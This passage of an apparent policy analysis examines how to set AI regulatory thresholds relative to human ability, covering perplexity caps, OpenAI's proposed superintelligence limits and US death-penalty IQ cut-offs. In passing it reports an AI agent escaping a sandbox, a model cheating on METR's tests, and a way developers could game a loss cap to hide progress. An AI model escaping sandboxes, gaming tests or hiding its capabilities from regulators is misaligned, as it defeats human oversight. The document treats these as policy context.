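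The OECD's scales define abilities more consistently than they define the comparison group, which the OECD acknowledges is average people on some scales and experts on others. No human meets some of the level 5 descriptions. In language, the system has to learn any language "on the fly from small datasets", and in social interaction it needs unlimited memory. Failing to reach level 5 therefore doesn't show that a system is below human level, since every human might fail too. The OECD criticizes Google DeepMind's "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and hard to measure, but a regulator would have at least as much trouble testing for these level 5 abilities.

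The stability of human ability also helps only while models are within the human range, and they may not stay there long.

### When models passed each group

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, estimated when AI models surpassed various groups of people. It used a scale by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

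| Group | Score | When models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet (GPT-5 had 2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

These dates apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks. One reader objected that average people and experts still have jobs. The lab replied that a model at expert level matches experts on closed-ended questions, which doesn't mean it could replace them.

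Most groups are placed using only two to four results. The result for skilled generalists on a mathematics benchmark comes from one doctoral student in computer science. The results for top performers come from the best player of a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist scored 90% across questions of all difficulties, but the lab entered this as a score on the hardest questions alone, which probably places top performers too high.

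The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The lab had removed 8 of 38, mostly tests of common sense. With those included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because researchers had tested ordinary people mainly on everyday questions that AI found hard, and experts on science questions that people also find hard. Using a single scale means assuming that anyone who can solve a harder problem can also solve an easier one, but models often solve the harder problem and fail the easier one.

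The forecast for top performers now looks too late, at least in mathematics. The lab's data include teams of about 40 mathematicians and students who together solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026).

### How much warning a series of triggers gives

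A legislator might set duties at several percentiles so that reaching one gives warning of the next. By the lab's dates, models took roughly two and a half years to go from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert. Suppose domain experts are at the 99th percentile of adults, ability follows a bell curve, and models improve at a steady pace. Models would then take about 16 months to go from the 50th percentile to the 90th, 13 months to reach the 99th, and another 10 months to reach the 99.9th. The steps get shorter because each covers a smaller difference in ability.

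That would be enough time to write guidance, but perhaps not to pass a law. Progress on a single skill can be much faster. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best scores went from almost nothing to around the human baseline in eight months. If models went from the median to the 99th percentile in that time, they would need less than four months to get from the 90th to the 99th. A regulator who tested every six months could find that a model had passed both percentiles since the last review.

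Models also improve in jumps. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 about seven months apart in 2024, and their scores in the JRC study differ by 1.43 levels. Triggers at levels 4 and 5 would have given no warning between these two models, because GPT-4o scored below both levels and o1 scored above both. Intermediate models might have helped, but only if their developer had tested and reported them.

Setting the trigger earlier would help more than spacing triggers more closely, which would not solve the problem because testers could not reliably tell neighbouring levels apart. The lab's scores rose by about 0.8 points a year between the average human and the domain expert. If a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready when models reach expert level, the duty to start building it should apply at a score of about 1.7, just above the skilled generalist. The drawback is that the duty would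 also apply to some models that never become dangerous.

A regulator can learn of a new model from its planned compute before any of these tests can be run. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit the chips to a large training run, typically three or four weeks before it begins. The regulator could then prepare human-difficulty tests and run them on early versions of the model before its release.

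## OpenAI's proposed limit on AI relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may surpass people. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, concerns superintelligence, a loose term for AI far more capable than people. The proposed limit would apply after a system had overtaken everybody and its percentile could rise no further, whereas most of the triggers discussed so far apply when a system catches up with some group of people.

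### What the proposal leaves open

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want a company to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

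Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies will fall behind unless their competitors follow the same rules. They cite OpenAI, which in September paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. They say the pause set OpenAI back against its competitors.

Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary that reuses OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because a company that could not show sufficient safeguards would have to stop. But if each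 company judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient, the proposal would add little to OpenAI's existing framework, under which OpenAI's leaders decide.

### People with or without AI

"Relative to people" could mean relative to the median adult, the best expert in each field or a large team. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the people may use AI. In another policy document, OpenAI wrote of AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". That is a demanding standard for superintelligence but a permissive baseline for a limit, because the more the people can do, the more capable AI may become.

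It could also produce a limit that never stops anyone. Suppose AI may score at most 20 points more than the best people on some scale of ability. Those people score 100 unaided, so the limit is 120. A company releases a model that scores 120, which complies. With its help, the same people reach 115, which raises the limit to 135. A model that scores 135 then complies too, and it lifts them to 130, which raises the limit to 150.

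This assumes that people with AI help nearly keep up with the AI, which may be wrong. On most tests in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. Experts might benefit more from a model's help, but if they also did worse than the model alone, the limit would rise more slowly.

OpenAI's safety framework already solves a similar problem by measuring the help a model gives to a novice against the tools available in 2021. A limit set relative to people with the tools of a fixed year would not rise whenever a company released a better model. The argument for letting the limit rise is that people with better tools may be able to supervise stronger systems. If so, the limit should depend on how well they supervise, which testers could measure by planting faults in a model's work and counting the faults that people find.

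### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for it eight days earlier.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that these later methods mostly draw on intelligence the model gained in pretraining. He therefore considers prediction the key to understanding AI's progress, and wants companies to compare perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety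 standards on it.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

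Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in the next, its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of 1. Raschka stresses that the score measures prediction, not success at tasks.

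### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An improvement the size of that from GPT-4o (about 0.904) to GPT-4.5 (about 0.876) took 15 months at the old rate and takes about two months at the new one.

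The models' gains in ability do not closely match their reductions in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models went from basic chatbots to systems that could do hours of software work. GPT-5.5's loss is close to that of GPT-4.5, which dates from early 2025. The loss then drops sharply with GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, and again with a model that OpenAI has not released.

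The blog also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for regulators, because they could forbid a loss below 0.7, but nobody could say beforehand what a model at 0.7 would be able to do.

Some of the recent acceleration may come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Ord also points out that the test text was code, which newer models train on more. Broader capability indices show no such break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the difference, which is that models vary in how well they use a longer output.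 Whatever the cause, successive limits based on loss would now come into force much faster than ones based on those indices.

### How well people predict text

To use perplexity relative to people, a regulator would need to know how people score. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this with two online games in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. The players were a convenience sample of staff and advisers from the researchers' lab and members of a Facebook group.

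In the first game, 60 people read random passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing the correct one and moving on to the next. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so the word fragments that models use as tokens may have put people at a disadvantage.

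That game measured accuracy. Perplexity is harder to measure in people because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In the second game, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token. One was correct, and the other came from GPT-2, a model from 2019. Players estimated the probability that a given candidate was correct, choosing from eleven values between 1% and 99%. Their answers show how many times more likely they considered one token than the other.

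These ratios determine the probability that a player assigned to the correct token. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought the second was twice as likely as the correct one and the third was as likely as the correct one. The correct token's probability would be 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25%. The researchers could not ask about all 50,000 tokens, so they estimated the sum from those that were plausible according to GPT-2.

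People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate is rough because it comes from 1,640 comparisons over 120 passages. Its main known bias makes people look better than they are, because with so few sampled tokens the method understates their perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues estimate that this bias is at most half a bit per token, a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity, which is much smaller than the gap they found between people and models. The method also assumes that all players share the same beliefs about the next token, so it gives one figure for people as a group and can't be used to find the perplexity of someone at the 90th percentile.

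There is little other data on how well people predict text. In a study by Goldstein and colleagues, 50 people guessed the words of a podcast, and their pooled guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. An earlier claim that people have a perplexity of 12, better than GPT-3's 20.5, came from a study that asked people to rate how human some sentences looked, then extrapolated far beyond the weak models used to fit its curve. Nobody appears to have repeated the perplexity game since 2022, or to have tried it on computer code, which OpenAI used for its figures.

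By this measure, machines had overtaken people by 2019, even though they could barely write a coherent page. All 13 models in OpenAI's data would presumably count as superhuman. The forum post *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks* argues that people could out-predict GPT-2 only on words chosen because they matter to us, such as the one that follows "Nairobi, the capital of". The loss gives the same weight to every token, including the choice between "but" and "however".

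This is an extreme failure of measurement invariance, because a person with worse perplexity than GPT-2 can run a hospital, while GPT-2 could not do even simple household tasks. The comparison with IQ is also misleading, because IQ is defined relative to a norming sample of people and perplexity is not. A limit on loss would not loosen automatically as human abilities grew, since nothing in the formula depends on people. Human ability would matter only in the separate judgement of whether people can still monitor the model.

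### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it.

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The way a company divides text into tokens can by itself change the reported loss. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90 and its company's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. Another company might cut the same passage into 90 tokens and report 1.00 for equally good predictions. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but companies would still need a shared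 test text that none of their models had seen.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) report the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
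|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but on the Virology Capabilities Test GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and o3 outscored 94%. A limit has to restrict the most a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates only the least it is likely to be able to do.

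He also warns that companies could game the measure through their choice of training methods and test format. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that gives the letter Z no chance of ever appearing, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. A subtler version would be hard to spot. If a developer made a model assign one token in every 100 a probability 22,000 times too low, its average loss would rise by 0.1. That would hide nearly eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, and might hardly affect the model's work if the tokens were unimportant. Developers have no reason to do this today because they want the loss to be low, but a legal limit would give them a reason.

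Kaplan's last objection is that companies under a cap might pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get a high score by cheating, as METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing in its tests. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

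These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. In Kaplan's own summary, Pachocki's "common limits" would be based on loss and other measurements, and companies would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But if loss can't distinguish GPT-4o from o3, the limits would have to depend largely on the other measurements.

Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors to work inside the companies, because the strongest models may never be released publicly. None of the three measures ranks a model against people, although the last requires some idea of how fast researchers would work without AI.

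### Reasons to track it anyway

Supporters mostly see perplexity as one useful number among several. Cotra calls it a natural metric to track and to set limits around. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to training compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan's post supports that point, since according to Faisal it discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. One study for the European Commission proposed raising the EU's threshold to that level.

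Lorica observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer can also calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an earlier warning than a test of the finished model. Don't Worry About the Vase accepts that different companies' figures may not be comparable at first, since the change between a company's successive models matters most. That seems right for monitoring, but a common limit would require comparable figures.

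Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow AI down. Using 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models. Improvements outside pretraining therefore accounted for 52% of the usual pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code or on web text, which weakens Ord's objection.

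If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would fully hold, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Kaplan's figures support his doubt. Claude Sonnet gained 10 points in about eight months with almost no change in loss, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points in about eleven months. Both rates are more than twice Ivanov's, though the two indices may not use identical units.

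### Measuring distance above the best person

A limit relative to people would need a scale that places people sensibly and continues beyond the best person. Google DeepMind's top level, better than 100% of humans, doesn't measure how far a system has surpassed them.

Chess has had such a scale for decades. A player's rating depends on results against other rated players, and the difference D between two ratings predicts the share of points that the stronger player will win:

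share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 400 points predicts a score of 91%, and a lead of 800 predicts 99%. The best human players are rated a little above 2,800, so a program rated 3,600 should score 99% against a champion. A program that scored 91% against that program would be rated 4,000. The scale has no upper limit, but higher ratings are less closely tied to human performance, because the best programs now get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs. The scale also requires contests that somebody wins. Two systems that both diagnose every patient correctly will always draw, even if one could handle far harder cases.

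*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human researcher at a leading AI company by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one. How much better the AI must be depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the median researcher produces one useful result a year and the best produces ten. The AI would need to produce 28 a year if the gap is a difference of nine results, but 1,000 if it is a factor of ten.

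The size of the group also matters, because a larger group usually has a more extreme best member. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. An AI system that exceeded the best person by twice the gap between that person and the median would be about 7.5 standard deviations above the median for the smaller group and 11.6 for the larger one. A drafter could avoid some of this dependence on group size by using the gap between the median and the 90th percentile, which can be estimated accurately from far fewer people.

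Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI" for systems that do better than top experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing at most about five times as much. Regulators could set higher thresholds by requiring ten or a hundred times the speed. Speed and cost are comparatively easy to check, and they determine how many copies of an expert-level system a company can run at once.

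The cost condition is better suited to forecasting economic change than to setting safety rules. A system that could design a new pathogen for 50 times an expert's fee would not meet the definition, although a government or a rich criminal could pay that much. The same system would meet it once computing became cheap enough, even if its abilities hadn't changed. The phrase "virtually every task" makes this another minimum rule.

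### What statements and bills call superintelligence

In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for such systems, but said it didn't know how to arrange this.

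In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports building it. A month earlier, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal programme to test AI systems, including for whether they could become superintelligent.

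| Definition | Range of tasks | Comparison group | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast, 2023 | Most domains | Experts, and a large corporation for total output | Exceeds them |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant |
| Senate bill, 2025 | Most domains or tasks | People, with no group named | Matches or exceeds them |
| OpenAI's policy document | Not stated | The smartest humans with AI help | Outperforms them |

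The Senate bill sets the lowest bar for ability. It requires a system only to match people in most domains, which other writers would call AGI, so a system at the level of the average adult might qualify as superintelligent. But the bill adds two conditions that don't depend on how the system compares with people. The system must be able to work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. A model that beat every scientist at answering questions but could act only when asked would not be superintelligent under the bill.

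OpenAI's forecast also compares AI with a corporation. A firm with 200,000 employees produces a lot mostly because it has so many workers, so a million copies of a fairly ordinary AI system might match its output even if no copy outperformed a good employee. A regulator worried about concentrated economic power might prefer this comparison, but one worried about whether people can understand an AI system's plans would care more about how capable each copy is.

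A ban needs only one threshold, and a court could decide over time what "significantly" means. Altman and Brockman want limits that change, so they need a scale for setting them. Perplexity is one such scale, but people rank below GPT-2 on it. The definitions that do mention people give no units.

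## IQ cut-offs in United States death-penalty law

For more than twenty years, American law has used a threshold based on rank among people to decide whom a state may execute. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that executing people with an intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the US Constitution forbids. The majority reasoned that such people are less to blame for their crimes because they are less able to learn from mistakes and control impulses, and that they are more likely to confess to crimes they did not commit.

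The clinical definitions the Court cited have three parts: intelligence well below average, serious limitations in everyday skills, and onset before the age of 18. The Court let the states decide how to apply them, and many states used an IQ of about 70 as the cut-off for the first part. Florida's statute defined the cut-off in purely statistical terms, requiring a test result "two or more standard deviations from the mean score", according to the Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014).

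### How testers set the scale

To norm an IQ test, its publisher gives it to a large sample of people and converts their raw points so that each age group has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, a study of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), notes that the first edition used a stratified national sample, one that matches the country's mix of groups, which was a novel idea at the time. It also reports that the norms for the latest edition, the WAIS-5, use data the publisher collected after the COVID-19 pandemic.

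On a bell curve, 2.3% of people score below 70, which is two standard deviations below the mean, and 4.8% score below 75. Raising the cut-off from 70 to 75 therefore roughly doubles the number of people it covers. In *Atkins*, the Court cited an estimate that 1% to 3% of people fall below a cut-off of "between 70 and 75", which fits 70 much better than 75. A leading professional body, now called the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), extended its cut-off from 70 to a range of 70 to 75 in 1992, then returned to about 70 in 2002.

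The choice of reference population has also caused disputes. Some prosecution experts have raised minority defendants' scores because of their race. This in effect ranks the defendants against a narrower group than the whole population, and it can move them above the cut-off.

### The range around a score of 71

Freddie Lee Hall, sentenced to death for murder in Florida, had nine IQ scores over 40 years, ranging from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left scores from 71 to 80. Florida's courts did not let anyone with a score above 70 present other evidence of disability, so Hall's claim failed by one point.

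The Supreme Court's answer relied on the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the typical size of the chance variation in one person's scores. With an SEM of 2.5 points, the ranges around a score of 71 are:

- 71 ± 2.5, or 68.5 to 73.5, with 68% confidence
- 71 ± 5, or 66 to 76, with 95% confidence

In Hall v. Florida (2014), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down Florida's rule, which barred defendants who scored above 70 on an IQ test from presenting further evidence of intellectual disability. If a score is within the test's margin of error, the state must let the defendant present other evidence, including evidence about everyday life. With a margin of five points, a cut-off of 70 becomes a range of 65 to 75, or from about the 1st percentile to the 5th. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority. The Court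 did not decide whether Hall himself was intellectually disabled.

In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that tests differ in their margins of error. The standard error of measurement (SEM) of Hall's latest test was 2.16, which gives a 95% range of 66.7 to 75.3. Alito could not tell whether the majority meant to protect everyone who scored up to 75 or only those whose range reached 70, and in the second case, whether the range should extend one SEM or two on either side of the score.

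He also thought the majority's rule distorted the burden of proof. States may require defendants to show that they are more likely than not to be disabled. On the usual reading of an SEM of 2.5, someone who scores 71 has about a 34% chance of a true IQ of 70 or below, and someone who scores 75 has about a 2% chance. Neither meets that standard. But the rule only lets these defendants present more evidence, and they can still lose.

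The justices' count of state laws also depended on a reference population. The majority found that 41 states would not automatically allow the execution of someone with an IQ score of 71. Alito replied that 19 of them needed no IQ rule because they had abolished or suspended the death penalty. Of the other 31 states, he counted 12 that considered the standard error of measurement (SEM), 10 that did not require it and 9 that had not taken a position.

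In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied the same reasoning to a score of 74 with a range of 69 to 79. Texas judges had disregarded the bottom of the range because the prisoner might have been depressed or made little effort during the test. The Court rejected this because additional sources of error in one person's test cannot narrow the range.

### Ageing norms

Average performance on IQ tests rose through the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. *Standard of practice and Flynn Effect testimony in death penalty cases*, a review of the research, puts the American gain at about three points a decade. A test with old norms therefore compares people with a lower-scoring group and gives them scores that are too high.

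If a defendant scores 74 on a test with 20-year-old norms, the correction is 0.3 points for each of the 20 years, or six points. The corrected score is 68, below the usual cut-off of 70. After 20 years, the average person scores 106 on the old norms, and only 0.8% of people score below 70, compared with 2.3% when the norms were new. Without the correction, the law would protect about a third as many people, even though its wording had not changed.

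Scores drop all at once when a publisher updates a test's norms. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), a study of children aged 7 to 15, found that a new edition of a test typically lowered their main scores by about three to seven points, depending on their age and the type of score. A child's score could therefore fall below 70 because the publisher had updated the test.

Courts differ in how they treat the Flynn effect. In *In re Cathey*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals allowed judges to "consider" it as a general reason to doubt a score, but preferred retesting with recent norms to subtracting points. Retesting is a sensible way to measure a defendant's present ability, but an adult's new score cannot replace the childhood scores in school records, which often matter most because the disability must begin before age 18.

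Tennessee's courts refused to lower a prisoner's IQ scores for either the Flynn effect or measurement error, according to the federal appeal *Byron Black v. Wayne Carpenter*. *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals rules against Flynn effect adjustment* (2017), a blog post by a psychologist who has argued for such corrections, reports that the prisoner also lost on this point in the federal court. *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard* reports that a different federal appeals court considered both when reviewing the scores in an Alabama case. In the law review article *A More Intelligent and Just "Atkins"*, Young argues that such inconsistency blurs the line between life and death.

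The size of the correction is also uncertain. The AAIDD includes the Flynn effect in its diagnostic criteria, but Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, asked whether the traditional rate still holds in the 2020s. They used two studies, in which 186 and 98 people took both the new test and an older one. If the rate were only one point a decade, the defendant with a 74 on 20-year-old norms would have a corrected score of 72 instead of 68. A statute that fixed the correction at 0.3 points a year could therefore also go out of date.

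### Five scores for one man

In 1998, an Alabama jury convicted Joseph Clifton Smith of beating a man to death during a robbery. Smith took five IQ tests over about 35 years, and the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) lists his scores as 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All are above 70, but some of the error ranges reach it. The range for the 72 was 69 to 75. The last 74 came from a test given by the state's expert and had a range of 70 to 79, and the 78 came from a test given by the defence expert and had a range of 72 to 83.

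Alabama's courts rejected Smith's claim. A federal judge later called it a "close case", looked at evidence about his daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. The federal appeals court agreed in 2023 and seemed to treat the bottom of the range for his lowest score as decisive. The Supreme Court asked for clarification, and the appeals court replied that it had considered all the evidence together. The Supreme Court then took the case to decide how courts should combine several IQ scores.

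On 10 December 2025, the justices heard two hours of argument on multiple scores, everyday functioning and how much freedom the states have, according to JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025). They pressed Smith's lawyer to say when scores alone could settle a claim. By Alito's account, the lawyer first conceded that several high scores could outweigh a 71, then suggested that courts must always look further if the range for any score falls below 70.

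Alabama proposed several ways of combining the scores. The table shows the result for Smith under each one, and under the rule the appeals court seemed to use in 2023.

| Method | Result for Smith | Does it reach 70? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range for the lowest score | 69 | Yes |
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Overlap of the five ranges, at ±5 points each | 73 to 77 | No |
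| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 (70.8 to 76.3) | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 (69.4 to 75.2) | Yes |

Alito described the composite as mathematically rigorous. It ranks a person's combined result among the combined results that other people would get on the same tests. It is lower than Smith's average because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. Smith's scores are a total of 127 points below the mean, so his composite is

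100 − 127/√(5 + 20r)

where r is the correlation between any two of the tests. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals that assume an SEM of three points for each test. Alito would let courts reject a claim on the scores alone only if this interval stays above 70. At a correlation of 0.8 it does not, so his preferred method might have required the further evidence that he thought unnecessary. No expert in the case calculated a composite.

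The AAIDD told the Court that scores grouped far below 100 suggest a true score even further from 100, and attributed this to regression to the mean. That explanation seems wrong, because regression to the mean normally moves an estimate towards 100. But the composite does move away from 100, for the reason just given.

Rules that rely on a person's single highest or lowest score are unreliable when the person has taken many tests. Suppose the standard error of measurement is 2.5 points and errors on different tests are independent. A person with a true IQ of 73 who takes five tests has a 58% chance of scoring 70 or below at least once, which would meet the cut-off if the lowest score decides. If the highest score decides, a person with a true IQ of 68 who takes five tests has the same 58% chance of scoring above 70 at least once and losing the claim.

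Alito trusted high scores more than low ones because illness, anxiety or deliberate failure can lower a score, and he saw no reason why a test would overestimate someone's ability. Defendants facing execution do have a strong motive to score low. But the majority in Hall's case had listed practice on earlier tests and lucky guesses as causes of inflated scores, and old norms can also inflate them.

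On 21 May 2026, the Court dismissed the case without deciding it. Alabama Daily News reports that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices to form the majority. The lower court's ruling stands, so Alabama cannot execute Smith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that nobody had tested the competing methods in the lower courts, and that even the parties agreed the Constitution requires no single formula. A month later, the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that he is likely to be executed even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible.

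### Evidence about everyday life

To prove intellectual disability, a defendant must show both a low IQ score and serious problems with everyday skills, such as communicating, handling money or living independently. Courts look at school reports, medical histories and the testimony of relatives. This protects against misleadingly low scores, since a defendant who fails the test on purpose must still explain any evidence of a normal working life.

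The evidence in Smith's case conflicted. Alabama Daily News reports that he did arithmetic at kindergarten level and read at the level of a nine- or ten-year-old at the time of the crime. A later test put his reading at the level of a 16- or 17-year-old, which the state's expert called "totally inconsistent with intellectual disability". The judge also considered that he had failed to keep a bank account and had trouble buying groceries.

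The justices disagree about whether evidence of everyday functioning can help establish low intelligence. Sotomayor, following the professional bodies, would use it to interpret IQ scores near the cut-off. Alito treats intelligence and everyday functioning as separate requirements, so in his view trouble with groceries cannot show that a man who scored 74 really has an IQ of 70. Clinicians seem to have the better argument about diagnosis, because they use the score mainly as a sign of how someone copes. But Alito has a point about the law, because a judge who uses the same evidence for both requirements partly merges them.

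### A fixed number or a judgement

The argument for a fixed number is that two defendants with the same score get the same answer, and their lawyers can predict it. Alito warned that without one, these hearings become "battles of experts", and both lower courts admitted that Smith's fate largely depended on which expert the judge believed. In *Atkins*, the state's expert testified that Daryl Atkins, who scored 59, was of at least average intelligence, but had not given him an intelligence test.

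IQ scores depend on chance and the age of the test's norms as well as on ability, so equal scores do not mean equal ability. Suppose two brothers are equally able, and one scores 69 on a new test. The other, tested on 20-year-old norms, would be expected to score 75, so a strict cut-off at 70 would protect only the first from execution. Even on a single test with a standard error of measurement of 2.5 points, a person with a true IQ of 68 has about a 16% chance of scoring 71 or higher, and nobody can correct that mistake after an execution. In Hall v. Florida, neither Florida nor its supporters could name a medical professional who favoured the strict cut-off.

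A state could get much of the predictability by fixing the procedure instead. It could specify which tests count, how to correct for old norms and how to combine the scores, and leave only the close cases to a judge. Experts would still disagree, but only about cases that the scores don't resolve.

### What a drafter can take from the courts

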